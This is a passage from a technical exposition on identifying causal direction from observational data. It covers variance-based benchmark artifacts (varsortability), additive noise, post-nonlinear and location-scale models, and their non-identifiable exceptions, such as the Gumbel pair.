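The same can happen with any correlated Gaussian pair. If the correlation is ρ, with ρ² below 1, the forward model has equal variances only when Var(Y)/Var(X) is 1/(1 − ρ²), and the reverse model only when it is 1 − ρ². In the example ρ² is 1/2, so these ratios are 2 and 1/2, and halving the recorded values of Y moves the data from the first to the second. At any other ratio neither model has equal variances, and a large enough sample would show this. But someone who compares only the two variances will still infer a direction.

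Peters and Bühlmann note that rescaling the variables can give any linear Gaussian model equal noise variances, but only somebody who already knew the noise variances could choose the right units. They therefore call such a rescaling "fine-tuned" and treat it as artificial. This is a fair reply to the worry that an exact fit in the wrong direction will occur by accident, but ordinary units can put the variances in the wrong order without any tuning. At the German weather stations, temperature falls by several degrees per kilometre of altitude. With altitude in kilometres, temperature has the larger variance and the rule correctly picks altitude as the cause, but with altitude in metres, altitude has the larger variance and the rule wrongly picks temperature.

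Non-Gaussianity does not have this problem, because multiplying a variable by a constant neither creates nor destroys independence.

### Benchmarks that give away the direction

Since researchers rarely know the true causal structure of real data, they often test their algorithms on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the variances in the usual simulations reveal much of this structure. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of causal arrows without loops.) Noise accumulates from one variable to the next, so effects tend to vary more than their causes. *Varsortability* measures this tendency as the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with a smaller variance to one with a larger variance. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance recovers the causal order, and 0.5 means that the variances are uninformative.

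An algorithm can exploit this pattern without anybody intending it to. Several algorithms choose the arrows that minimise the total squared error, which for two variables is the variance of the supposed cause plus the residual variance of the supposed effect:

$$
\begin{aligned}
X \to Y:&\quad \mathrm{Var}(X) + (1 - \rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y),\\
Y \to X:&\quad \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (1 - \rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X).
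\end{aligned}
$$

The first total minus the second is ρ²(Var(X) − Var(Y)). Least squares therefore selects the variable with the smaller variance as the cause, regardless of the true direction. This choice is correct whenever Var(E) > (1 − b²)Var(X), which includes every case where the slope is 1 or more in absolute value.

In the simulations, the absolute values of the slopes and the standard deviations of the noise both lie between 0.5 and 2. Reisach and colleagues calculate that, with these choices, a cause with no causes of its own has a smaller variance than its effect more than 93% of the time. So on such simulated pairs, a rule that uses only the two variances would look like an excellent method of causal discovery.

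The same problem arises when learning whole networks. Varsortability, the degree to which variance increases from cause to effect, averaged above 0.94 in the linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. Reisach and colleagues built a baseline that sorted the variables by variance and regressed each one on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two algorithms that learn all the arrows at once by continuous optimisation. When they standardised the data, dividing each variable by its standard deviation, NOTEARS did far worse. On real measurements of signalling proteins, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

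The problem persists in a benchmark of simulated time series, for which *Composable Causality* (2026) reports an average varsortability of 0.93. On a scale where 1 is perfect, sorting by variance scored 0.93 on this benchmark and a dedicated causal method scored 0.99. Methods whose results do not depend on units did not benefit from the link between variance and causal order.

Standardising removes this leak completely when there are only two variables, because both variances become 1. In larger networks, another pattern remains after standardising. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, found that in simulated data the share of a variable's variance that all the others can explain also tends to rise from causes to effects. With two variables, that share is ρ² for both, so it cannot favour either direction.

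It is debatable whether such patterns are a fault. Kugler and colleagues point out that "effects vary more than their causes" is an assumption about the world like any other, and they cite evidence that it may hold for some real data. They see no agreed principle for removing it from benchmarks while accepting, say, non-Gaussian noise. There is at least one good reason to remove it when the two variables have unrelated units, because the assumption then has no definite meaning until somebody picks the units. The assumption may be false even when the variables share a unit. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the dart's distance from the target may well vary less than the player's distance from the board.

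## Assuming a nonlinear relation with additive noise

Many relations are not straight lines. The additive noise model keeps the independent noise of the linear model but allows any function f:

$$Y = f(X) + E, \qquad E \text{ independent of } X.$$

*Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) showed that a nonlinear f can make the causal direction identifiable without non-Gaussian noise. If X and E are both Gaussian, the direction is identifiable unless f is linear. With other distributions, there are further exceptions, including a few linear models.

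### A distribution that shifts without changing shape

The joint density of an additive noise model is $p(x, y) = p_X(x)\,p_E(y - f(x))$. Among cases with X = x, the distribution of Y is the noise distribution shifted by f(x), so its spread, skewness and number of peaks are the same for every x. A reverse model X = r(Y) + E′ holds only if the distribution of X among cases with Y = y also changes only in position as y varies, and usually it doesn't.

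Hoyer and colleagues illustrate this with Gaussian X and E and the function f(x) = x + x³. If X and E are both standard normal, Y has standard deviation 1 at every value of X. In the other direction, X has a standard deviation of about 0.45 when Y = 0, but only about 0.08 when Y = 10. The spread changes because the slope of f is 1 at x = 0 and 13 at x = 2, and where the curve is steeper, the same error in Y corresponds to a smaller error in X. No choice of r can remove this difference, because r shifts the distribution of X without changing its width.

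At the extremes, then, Y predicts X very accurately, but this is not evidence that Y is the cause. Ni (2026) makes the general point in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a reverse regression may predict well and still leave residuals that depend on the predictor.

### The condition for a reverse model

To find every exception, Hoyer and colleagues work with logarithms of densities. Assume that all densities are positive everywhere and that all functions have three derivatives. Write ξ for the log density of X and ν for the log density of E. The log joint density is then

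$$\pi(x, y) = \nu(y - f(x)) + \xi(x).$$

Suppose that a reverse model exists as well. With $\tilde\nu$ for the log density of E′ and η for that of Y, the same function is

$$\pi(x, y) = \tilde\nu(x - r(y)) + \eta(y).$$

Differentiating this second expression twice with respect to x, and once with respect to each variable, gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi}{\partial x^2} = \tilde\nu''(x - r(y)), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \pi}{\partial x\,\partial y} = -r'(y)\,\tilde\nu''(x - r(y)).$$

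The unknown noise distribution cancels when we divide the first by the second. What remains is −1/r′(y), which depends on y alone. A reverse model therefore requires

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{\partial^2 \pi/\partial x^2}{\partial^2 \pi/\partial x\,\partial y}\right) = 0$$

wherever the denominator is not zero.

We can now compute the same ratio from the forward model. Its derivatives are

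$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi}{\partial x^2} = \nu''(f')^2 - \nu' f'' + \xi'', \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \pi}{\partial x\,\partial y} = -\nu'' f',$$

where ν and its derivatives take the argument y − f(x), and f and ξ take the argument x. Dividing, differentiating with respect to x, setting the result to zero and solving for ξ‴ gives the equation of Hoyer and colleagues:

$$\xi''' = \xi''\left(\frac{f''}{f'} - \frac{\nu''' f'}{\nu''}\right) - 2\nu'' f'' f' + \nu' f''' + \frac{\nu'\nu''' f'' f'}{\nu''} - \frac{\nu'(f'')^2}{f'}.$$

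If an additive noise model also fits in the reverse direction, the original model's function, noise distribution and cause distribution satisfy this equation at every x and y where ν″f′ is not zero.

### What "generic" means

If we fix the function, the noise distribution and a value of y for which ν″f′ is zero at no more than countably many x, everything on the right except ξ″ is a known function of x. The equation is then a first-order linear equation for ξ″, so the value of ξ″ at one point determines it everywhere. Integrating twice to recover ξ adds two more constants, so the log densities that allow a reverse model lie in a space of at most three dimensions. Requiring the density to integrate to 1 fixes one of the three constants and leaves two free.

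The space of all log densities has infinitely many dimensions, so for a given function and noise, nearly all distributions of the cause lie outside the small family that allows a reverse model, much as nearly all points in a room lie off a given line. This is what researchers mean when they call additive noise models "generically" identifiable. The family may even be empty, because the calculation used only one value of y, whereas the equation has to hold for every y with the same ξ.

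The result doesn't give the probability that a distribution belongs to the family, because there is no standard way to draw a density at random. It also doesn't give a distribution's distance from the family. A distribution can lie outside the family but so close to it that a few hundred observations would be too few to detect the difference, just as they are often too few to distinguish nearly Gaussian noise from Gaussian noise.

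The assumption of positive densities matters too. Let X be uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Let f be 0 on the first interval and 2 on the second, rising smoothly in the gap between them, and let E be uniform between 0 and 1. The points (X, Y) then fill two squares on the diagonal, and exchanging X and Y leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The function is nonlinear, but it bends only in the gap, where there are no data. Hoyer and colleagues give an example of this kind, call it somewhat artificial, and exclude it by requiring positive densities.

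### Gaussian variables and curves that turn back

If X and E are both Gaussian, ξ″ and ν″ are negative constants, say D and C, and the third derivatives of ξ and ν are zero. Multiplying the equation by f′ leaves

$$f''\left(D - 2C(f')^2\right) + \nu'\left(f' f''' - (f'')^2\right) = 0.$$

For any x, we can choose the y at which the noise equals its mean. At that y, ν′ is zero and the second term disappears, so either f″ is zero or (f′)² equals D/(2C). Since D/(2C) is a constant and a function with constant slope has no curvature, f″ is zero everywhere and f is a straight line. So if X and E are both Gaussian, only the linear model is reversible.

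In fact only the noise needs to be Gaussian. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, derive this from a result of Zhang and Hyvärinen, and it also follows from the differential equation. With Gaussian noise and an arbitrary cause, the equation becomes

$$f'\xi''' = f''\xi'' - 2C f''(f')^2 + \nu'\left(f' f''' - (f'')^2\right).$$

Keep x fixed and vary y. Then ν′ takes every real value while nothing else changes, so its coefficient has to be zero. This makes f″/f′ a constant k, and f is either a straight line or an exponential curve with slope $f'(x) = a e^{kx}$. For the exponential curve the solution is

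$$\xi''(x) = -2Ca^2 e^{2kx} + B e^{kx},$$

with B a free constant. Since C is negative, the first term is positive and eventually dominates. The log density would then rise without limit on one side, and no probability density does that. For the straight line, the equation reduces to ξ‴ = 0, which makes the cause Gaussian. With Gaussian noise, the linear Gaussian pair is therefore the only exception.

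For other noise distributions, Zhang and Hyvärinen list the remaining cases in which the direction is not identifiable, and f is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in all of them. Peters and colleagues conclude that the direction is identifiable whenever f takes the same value at two different points, again for smooth, positive densities. For example, suppose Y = X² + E, where X and E are independent and standard normal. When Y = 4, the density of X peaks at about 1.9 and −1.9, where it is more than 400 times the density at 0. When Y = −1, it has a single peak at 0. An additive-noise model from Y to X would require these two distributions to have the same shape and differ only by a shift, so no such model fits.

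Friedman and Nachman had earlier pointed to non-invertible functions as a clue to the causal direction. The example x + x³ shows that the direction can be identified without this clue, since the function increases everywhere and is therefore invertible.

### A straight line with a curved reverse

The best-known exception outside the Gaussian family uses the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution common in models of yearly maxima such as flood levels. Its density is $\exp(-u - e^{-u})$. Let X and E both have this distribution, independently, and let f(x) = −x, so that

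$$Y = -X + E.$$

Multiplying the density of X by the density of the noise at y + x gives the joint density

$$e^{-x - e^{-x}} \cdot e^{-(x+y) - e^{-(x+y)}} = \exp\left(-2x - y - e^{-x}(1 + e^{-y})\right).$$

For the reverse model, Hoyer and colleagues take

$$r(y) = \log(1 + e^{-y}), \qquad p_Y(y) = e^{-y - 2r(y)}, \qquad p_{E'}(u) = e^{-2u - e^{-u}}.$$

The noise in this model is E′ = X − r(Y). Because $e^{-(x - r(y))} = e^{-x}(1 + e^{-y})$, the product of the two densities is

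$$e^{-y - 2r(y)} \cdot e^{-2x + 2r(y) - e^{-x}(1 + e^{-y})} = \exp\left(-2x - y - e^{-x}(1 + e^{-y})\right).$$

The terms with r(y) cancel, and the joint density is the same as before. Both directions fit exactly.

This follows from the familiar fact that the ratio of two independent waiting times with a standard exponential distribution is independent of their sum. If A and B are two such times, then −log A and −log B are independent Gumbel variables, which can serve as X and E. Then Y = log(A/B), and the reverse noise is E′ = −log(A + B). Since Y is a function of the ratio and E′ is a function of the sum, E′ is independent of Y.

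X and E are not Gaussian, so by the theorem for linear models no *linear* reverse model exists. The function r is far from straight, since it is close to −y for very negative y and close to 0 for large positive y. Somebody who assumes a linear relation will therefore conclude from these data that X causes Y. If curves are also allowed, the question stays open, because a system in which Y causes X through r would produce exactly the same data. In that system, the linear analysis would get the direction wrong, and its residuals would show no problem at any sample size.

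The example also shows what the small family of exceptions looks like. For f(x) = −x and Gumbel noise, the differential equation shrinks to ξ‴ = −ξ″, and its solutions are

$$\xi(x) = c_1 e^{-x} + c_2 x + c_3.$$

These are the three dimensions of the theorem, and the Gumbel density is the case c₁ = c₂ = −1, c₃ = 0.

A small change to the model can remove such an exception. Peters and colleagues derive the conditions under which a reverse model exists for a wider group of linear models in which both log densities have this form, and they describe the parameters as fine-tuned. If X and E both keep the standard Gumbel distribution, the slope must be −1, so neither Y = X + E nor Y = −1.1X + E has a reverse. With a slope of −1.1, though, it would presumably take a great many observations to notice.

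### Whole numbers, categories and cycles

Derivatives can't be used when the variables are discrete, but counting the possible values of the noise is often enough to rule out the reverse model. Let X be the roll of a die, let E be a coin toss worth 0 or 1, and let Y = X + E. If Y is 1, X must be 1, but if Y is 2, X can be 1 or 2. The noise in a reverse model would then have one possible value when Y is 1 and two when Y is 2, so it could not be independent of Y.

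*Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) turns this argument about corners into a complete description of when a reverse model exists for integers, provided that X or Y has finitely many values. A reverse model exists only in the discrete counterpart of the two squares, where the possible values of X split into blocks that are shifted copies of each other, with the same relative probabilities inside each block. The function must also be constant on each block, and the noise must never make the values of Y from two blocks overlap.

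For quantities that run in a circle, such as wind directions or days of the week, Peters and colleagues let the addition wrap around. The noisy channel that flips zeros and ones at the same rate is an example, since a flip adds 1 and 1 + 1 wraps around to 0. The channel's direction can't be identified when zeros and ones are sent equally often, and the same exception holds on larger circles. If X is uniform and f is a rotation, then X equals Y rotated back, minus the noise, and that noise is independent of Y. They conjecture that the direction is identifiable whenever f is not constant and X, Y and the noise are neither uniform nor fixed at one value. This can't be quite right as stated, because the block patterns for integers also work on a circle large enough to hold them. Peters and colleagues prove only that when X and the noise can each take every value on their circles, a reverse model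 requires their probabilities to satisfy at least one extra equation.

Categories without any order or cycle are harder, because "adding noise" to a blood group has no natural meaning. The idea makes sense in one special case, where the effect takes the value f(X) with some fixed probability and otherwise takes each of the remaining values with equal probability. Ni warns that some restrictions that help with several categories become useless for variables with only two values. Ordinary addition, for instance, cannot produce a table like the one on exercise and sleep, because f(X) + E takes at least three different values if f is not constant and the noise varies.

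### When there is no noise

At the opposite extreme, Y may be an exact and invertible function of X. Then X is also an exact function of Y, so the residuals are always zero in both directions. A constant is independent of everything, so the additive noise model fits perfectly both ways. The theorem of Hoyer and colleagues does not apply, because noise that is always zero has no density.

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, propose a different assumption for this case, and call the resulting method information-geometric causal inference. They assume that the density of the cause has nothing to do with the shape of the function. In particular, causes should not crowd together where the function is steep. Scale both variables to run from 0 to 1 and let f be increasing. The assumption is then

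$$\int_0^1 p_X(x) \log f'(x)\,dx = \int_0^1 \log f'(x)\,dx.$$

The average slope of f is 1, so the average logarithm of the slope, on the right, is negative unless f(x) = x. The left side equals H(Y) − H(X), the entropy of the effect minus the entropy of the cause. If the assumption holds, the cause therefore has the higher entropy, and the method picks the more evenly spread variable as the cause.

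If Y = X² and X is uniform on [0, 1], X has entropy 0 and Y has entropy log 2 − 1, or about −0.31, so the method correctly picks X as the cause. If X instead has density 2x, which is highest where the parabola is steepest, Y is uniform with entropy 0, X has entropy of about −0.19, and the method wrongly picks Y. The data cannot be used to detect this mistake, because a uniform Y and the square root function satisfy the method's assumption exactly.

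Janzing, Steudel and colleagues (2014), in *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference*, defend the assumption with a counting argument. Because the slope averages 1, it can exceed 10 on at most a tenth of the interval. If most observations fall on such a steep stretch, one may doubt that their positions are unrelated to the function. The argument depends on how "evenly spread" is defined. Daniušis and colleagues also describe a version that measures departure from a Gaussian instead of a uniform distribution, and it can give the opposite answer, although this was surprisingly rare in their experiments. Some tests on noisy data have gone well, but Janzing and colleagues call the theory for noisy relations preliminary.

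### From a one-way fit to a cause

The theorem for noisy relations implies that if X causes Y with additive noise, there is usually no additive noise model from Y to X. It does not imply the converse that researchers with real data need, which is that X causes Y if an additive noise model fits only from X to Y. Y might instead cause X through a mechanism without additive noise, and the resulting joint distribution might happen to fit an additive noise model from X to Y. The general construction with conditional distribution functions produces such a mechanism for any joint distribution.

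One could rule this out by assuming that all causal mechanisms have additive noise, but they don't. The property does not even survive leaving out an intermediate variable, as *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics* (2023) notes for nonlinear models. Suppose that Z = X + E₁ and Y = Z² + E₂, with independent standard normal noise at each step. Somebody who records only X and Y is dealing with

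$$Y = X^2 + 2XE_1 + E_1^2 + E_2,$$

and the variance of Y given X = x is 4x² + 3. Both steps have additive noise, but the combination does not.

Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, offer a defence that does without that assumption. They ask what would have to be true if Y were the cause. An additive noise model from X to Y has the log joint density ν(y − f(x)) + ξ(x). Differentiating it twice with respect to y gives ν″, and differentiating it once with respect to each variable gives −f′ν″. The first plus 1/f′ times the second is therefore zero. Now split the log joint density into log p(y) and m(x, y), the logarithm of p(x | y). Since log p(y) does not vary with x, this becomes

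$$(\log p_Y)''(y) = -\left(m_{yy} + \frac{m_{xy}}{f'(x)}\right),$$

where the subscripts on m stand for partial derivatives.

If Y is the cause, the left side involves only the distribution of the cause, and m on the right describes the mechanism that produces the effect. For any fixed x at which f′ is not zero, the mechanism and the number f′(x) determine the curvature of log p(y) at every y. The slope of log p(y) at one point then fixes the whole distribution. The mechanism would therefore determine the distribution of its own cause up to two numbers, although the cause should be free to have any distribution.

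In the weather station example, suppose that temperature at a given altitude has exactly additive noise. If altitude is the cause, the weather service can close half of its mountain stations at random and the additive noise model will still fit, because the distribution of temperatures at each altitude stays the same. If temperature were the cause, with a mechanism that happened to produce the same data, the additive fit from altitude to temperature would be a coincidence of the present mix of temperatures. Nearly any change in that mix, with the mechanism unchanged, would destroy the fit.

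Janzing and Steudel measure the size of the coincidence with Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Two objects share algorithmic information, written I, to the extent that a program for both is shorter than two separate programs. Up to a constant that depends on the programming language, they prove that

$$I(P_Y : P_{X \mid Y}) \;\geq\; K(P_Y) - K\big(y_0, (\log p_Y)'(y_0)\big) - K\big(x_0, f'(x_0)\big),$$

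where x₀ and y₀ are any two points with finite descriptions. The shared information is at least the complexity of P(Y) minus the cost of writing down a few numbers. They combine this with a principle due to Lemeire and Dirkx, that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism acting on it share no such information. If P(Y) is complex, Y is then an implausible cause.

The argument is weak when P(Y) is simple. A Gaussian distribution needs only a mean and a variance, and the two numbers one must add to the mechanism take just as much information to specify. The bound is then about zero, as it should be, since a linear Gaussian pair fits an additive noise model in both directions. But other simple distributions also weaken the case against Y as the cause, even where the theorem of Hoyer and colleagues rules out a reverse additive noise model. Janzing and Steudel therefore consider the conclusion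 more reliable the more complex P(Y) is.

Nobody can calculate how complex P(Y) is, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and nobody knows the true distributions. Janzing and Steudel therefore also prove a version for variables with finitely many values that only approximately follow an additive noise model. For typical distributions, the shared information that a sample can guarantee grows with the logarithm of the sample size, as long as the residuals still appear independent. Janzing and Steudel deliberately avoid priors over distributions, so their argument doesn't yield a probability that X is the cause.

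It also depends on causes and mechanisms arising independently. Janzing and Steudel acknowledge that shared information may instead mean that the two did not. They are plainly not independent when a teacher grades on a curve, because the teacher adjusts the rule that turns exam scores into grades to fit the distribution of that year's scores.

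## Allowing a distorted effect or a changing spread

The additive noise model requires the effect to have the same spread and shape at every value of the cause, and many scatter plots visibly violate this. One reason can be that the measuring instrument stretches one part of the scale and squeezes another, which the post-nonlinear model allows for. The cause can also make the effect more or less predictable, and the location-scale noise model allows for this changing spread. The direction is usually still identifiable under both models, but each has its own exceptions, including some pairs whose direction the additive noise model can identify.

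### The instrument in the equation

The post-nonlinear model is

$$Y = g(f(X) + E), \qquad E \text{ independent of } X,$$

where g is invertible and f is not constant. Zhang and Hyvärinen, in *Distinguishing Causes from Effects using Nonlinear Acyclic Causal Models*, proposed it because three things often happen together: the cause acts nonlinearly (f), independent noise enters on the way (E), and the sensor distorts the result (g).

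Suppose that temperature at a given altitude has exactly additive noise, but that the weather stations record the electrical resistance of a thermistor, a component whose resistance falls steeply as it warms. One degree changes the resistance by more ohms at low temperatures than at high ones, so the recorded values spread more widely at high stations than at low ones. The additive noise model no longer fits, but the post-nonlinear model does. The analyst doesn't need to know the conversion curve, but it must be invertible. A thermometer that sticks at its lowest reading violates this condition, because nobody can recover the temperatures below that point.

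The post-nonlinear model has no separate distortion for the cause because f can absorb one. Replacing either variable by a strictly increasing function of itself therefore never changes whether the model fits. For continuous variables, the fit depends only on the ranks of the values. Within this class, the crowding of German weather stations near sea level cannot by itself favour a direction, because stretching the altitude scale until the stations were evenly spread would not change which directions fit.

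The class also includes multiplicative noise. Zhang and Hyvärinen point out that if X and N are positive and Y = X·N, then Y = exp(log X + log N), so f is the logarithm and g is the exponential function.

### Undoing both distortions

Suppose that a post-nonlinear model also fits in the reverse direction,

$$X = k(r(Y) + E'), \qquad E' \text{ independent of } Y,$$

with k invertible. Undo the outer function on each side by defining T = k⁻¹(X) and Z = g⁻¹(Y). The two models then become

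$$Z = f(k(T)) + E = h(T) + E, \qquad T = r(g(Z)) + E',$$

where h = f∘k, meaning that k acts first and f second. T contains the same information as X, so E is independent of T, and likewise E′ is independent of Z. Two post-nonlinear models between X and Y thus amount to two *additive* noise models between T and Z. The differential equation for additive noise applies again, with h in place of f and the log density of T in place of the log density of X.

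Because k belongs to the hypothetical reverse model, the equation restricts T and h rather than the observed X directly. With Gaussian noise, however, we can state the condition in terms of X, since a smooth post-nonlinear model fits both ways exactly when f is invertible and f(X) is Gaussian. As shown earlier, the only reversible additive noise model with Gaussian noise is the linear Gaussian one, so T must be Gaussian and h linear. Since f(X) equals h(T), f(X) must be Gaussian too. Conversely, if f is invertible and f(X) is Gaussian, then f(X) and g⁻¹(Y) are a linear Gaussian pair, so a reverse model exists.

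This makes ties possible in more cases than under additive noise, where X itself must be Gaussian and f a straight line. Any continuous cause has a function f that turns it into a Gaussian variable, and that function produces a tie. Such functions may not be rare in practice, because sums of many small independent influences tend towards the Gaussian. Zhang and Hyvärinen use this tendency when fitting the model. They first transform strongly non-Gaussian variables to Gaussian ones, on the grounds that g⁻¹(Y) is a sum and should not be far from Gaussian. If f(X) and E are each close to Gaussian for the same reason, the pair is close to a tie.

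### A product and a stretched scale

Let X and N be independent and standard lognormal, which means that their logarithms are standard normal, and let Y = X·N. X might be the area of a field and N its yield per hectare, which makes Y the harvest. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log Y = \log X + \log N,$$

which is the Gaussian pair Y = X + E from earlier. Its reverse is log X = ½ log Y + E′, with E′ = ½(log X − log N), and exponentiating gives

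$$X = \sqrt{Y} \cdot N', \qquad N' = \sqrt{X/N}.$$

N′ is independent of Y. In the forward model, doubling the area doubles the harvest. In the reverse model, quadrupling the harvest doubles the area, but changing the area doesn't affect the harvest.

An additive noise model fits this pair in neither direction, because the spread of Y is proportional to X and the spread of X is proportional to √Y. A statistician who saw the fan-shaped scatter plot would probably take logarithms to even out the spread. That is sensible, but it produces the one linear pair whose direction cannot be identified. Lognormal quantities are not unusual, because the product of many small independent factors is approximately lognormal.

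The other example is one that the additive noise model does orient. Let W and E be independent and standard normal, and let

$$X = \sinh(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}(e^W - e^{-W}), \qquad Y = W + E.$$

In terms of X, this is Y = arcsinh(X) + E, an additive noise model with Gaussian noise and a curved function, so there is no additive noise model from Y to X. The spread shows this clearly: the standard deviation of X is about 0.93 when Y = 0 and about 3.9 when Y = 4. But W and Y are again the familiar Gaussian pair, with W = Y/2 + E′, and therefore

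$$X = \sinh(Y/2 + E').$$

This is a post-nonlinear model from Y to X, with sinh as the distortion.

Two accounts now fit the same data. In one, X causes Y with a diminishing effect, and both instruments are accurate. In the other, Y causes X along a straight line, and the meter for X exaggerates large values. Someone who assumes additive noise will choose the first. If the second is true, that choice is wrong at any sample size, and the residuals will show no sign of the error. More readings from the same meter cannot show which account is true, but calibrating the meter might.

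### The five exceptions

Zhang and Hyvärinen worked out every case in which the post-nonlinear model fits in both directions, without assuming that the noise is Gaussian. These cases involve four families of densities.

A density is *log-mixed-linear-and-exponential* if

$$\log p(v) = c_1 e^{c_2 v} + c_3 v + c_4, \qquad c_1 < 0,\; c_2 c_3 > 0.$$

These are the distributions of the logarithm of a gamma variable, multiplied by a constant, so "log-gamma" is a convenient short name. The Gumbel distribution belongs to this family. A *generalised mixture of two exponentials* is a density proportional to some power of a weighted sum of two exponential functions:

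$$p(v) = C\,\big(a\,e^{\alpha v} + b\,e^{\beta v}\big)^{\gamma}.$$

The best-known member is the logistic distribution, which looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. A density is *one-sided asymptotically exponential* if the slope of log p(v) approaches a non-zero constant as v goes to plus infinity or to minus infinity, and *two-sided* if the slope does so at both ends.

| Case | Noise E | T = k⁻¹(X) | h = f∘k | Example |
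|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Gaussian | Gaussian | Linear | The lognormal and sinh pairs |
| II | Log-gamma | Log-gamma | Linear | The Gumbel pair Y = −X + E |
| III | Log-gamma | One-sided asymptotically exponential, but not log-gamma | Strictly monotonic, with slope tending to 0 at one end | |
| IV | Log-gamma | Generalised mixture of two exponentials | As in III | The Gumbel pair, with Y as the cause |
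| V | Generalised mixture of two exponentials | Two-sided asymptotically exponential | As in III | A numerical solution only |

The Gumbel pair appears twice because it can be modelled in both directions. From X to Y, the relation is a straight line with Gumbel noise. From Y to X, Y has a logistic distribution, the function is log(1 + e⁻ʸ), which flattens out for large y, and the noise is log-gamma.

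Zhang and Hyvärinen obtained the list by rewriting the differential equation as a sum of four products that must equal zero everywhere, where each product is a function of T times a function of E. Equations of this form have three known types of solution. Zhang and Hyvärinen checked each type and discarded solutions that cannot be probability densities. The proof is long, and they published only an outline. It assumes that the densities and functions have three derivatives, that the noise density is positive on the whole real line, and that the product of h′ and the second derivative of the log noise density is zero at most at isolated points. It therefore does not cover uniform noise, for example.

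They also checked two of the cases by simulation. For case II, they generated 2,000 pairs with log-gamma T and E and h(t) = −t, then set X = T/2 + ∛T and Y = tanh((h(T) + E)/8). They fitted post-nonlinear models in both directions, and an independence test found no dependence between the supposed cause and the estimated noise in either. Case V generally has no solution in elementary functions, so they solved its equations numerically and got the same result.

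T is hard to use because it depends on a model that may not exist. Two corollaries avoid it. First, if the noise is not Gaussian, log-gamma or a generalised mixture of two exponentials, the direction is identifiable for any cause and any functions. Student's t noise, for instance, meets this condition. Second, if f is not invertible, the direction is identifiable for any distortion, as in Y = g(X² + E). Both corollaries still need the smoothness and positivity assumptions. The first is also less useful with a small sample, because nearly Gaussian noise is then hard to distinguish from Gaussian noise.

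The list corrected Zhang and Hyvärinen's original proposal, which stated that, for invertible f, the direction is identifiable unless f(X) and E are both Gaussian. They relied on a theorem by Achard and Jutten about separating distorted mixtures of independent sources. The Gumbel pair contradicts both their claim and the theorem, because both directions fit even though its functions are invertible and neither f(X) nor E is Gaussian. The corrected list appears to have held up since. *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive heteroscedastic errors* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the full set of exceptions.

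### When the cause changes the spread

In a location-scale noise model, the cause determines the centre and the spread of the effect separately:

$$Y = f(X) + s(X)E, \qquad s(x) > 0, \qquad E \text{ independent of } X.$$

For example, poor households may all spend nearly everything they earn, while some rich households spend lavishly and others save. Income would then affect both the average and the spread of spending. If s is constant, the model reduces to additive noise.

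Ignoring a changing spread can lead to the wrong causal direction. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, show a simulated pair for which additive noise models fit almost equally well in both directions, but very slightly better in the wrong one. Location-scale models fit clearly better in the right direction.

A post-nonlinear model cannot replace the location-scale model. In a post-nonlinear model, the distribution of Y at X = x depends on x only through the single number f(x), so two values of x with the same f(x) must give Y the same spread. Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model*, chose the location-scale form partly for this reason. For example, suppose X affects only the spread of Y, and the median of Y is always 0. In a post-nonlinear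 model, the median of Y is g(f(x) + the median of E), which is constant only if f is constant, and then X has no effect on Y.

A location-scale model, in turn, can't represent a distribution of Y whose shape changes with X. For example, in the post-nonlinear model Y = (X + E)³ with standard normal E, the distribution of Y has a sharp peak and long tails at X = 0 but is almost Gaussian at X = 100. So neither class contains the other, although *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) describes the post-nonlinear model as the most general class with known sufficient conditions for identifiability.

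Immer and colleagues and Strobl and Lasko independently found the condition for a reverse location-scale model. Write π for the log joint density, with subscripts for partial derivatives, and let

$$G(x, y) = s(x)f'(x) + s'(x)\,(y - f(x)).$$

Differentiating the log density of the forward model shows that, wherever G is not zero,

$$\pi_{yy} + \frac{s}{G}\,\pi_{xy} + \frac{s'}{G}\,\pi_y = 0.$$

Now split π into η(y), the log density of Y, and m(x, y), the logarithm of p(x | y):

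$$\eta'' + \frac{s'}{G}\,\eta' = -\left(m_{yy} + \frac{s}{G}\,m_{xy} + \frac{s'}{G}\,m_y\right).$$

When s is constant, this is the equation that Janzing and Steudel used for additive noise. Given one value x₀ for which G is zero at no more than countably many y, the mechanism p(x | y) and the values and slopes of f and s at x₀ turn the equation into a linear equation for η′, and one value of η′ determines the rest. So, as with additive noise, if Y were the cause, the mechanism would almost completely determine the distribution of Y. Immer and colleagues, who also corrected a sign in Strobl and Lasko's equation, add that every other choice of x₀ gives another equation, and all of them must have the same solution.

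Reverse models are therefore rare in the same sense as before, but nobody has a complete list of them. Immer and colleagues call them "pathological cases", and *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) still does too. Xia and colleagues list fully characterising them as an open problem.

"Pathological" may suggest something stranger than what is needed. Take the joint density

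$$p(x, y) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2 + x^2y^2)\right).$$

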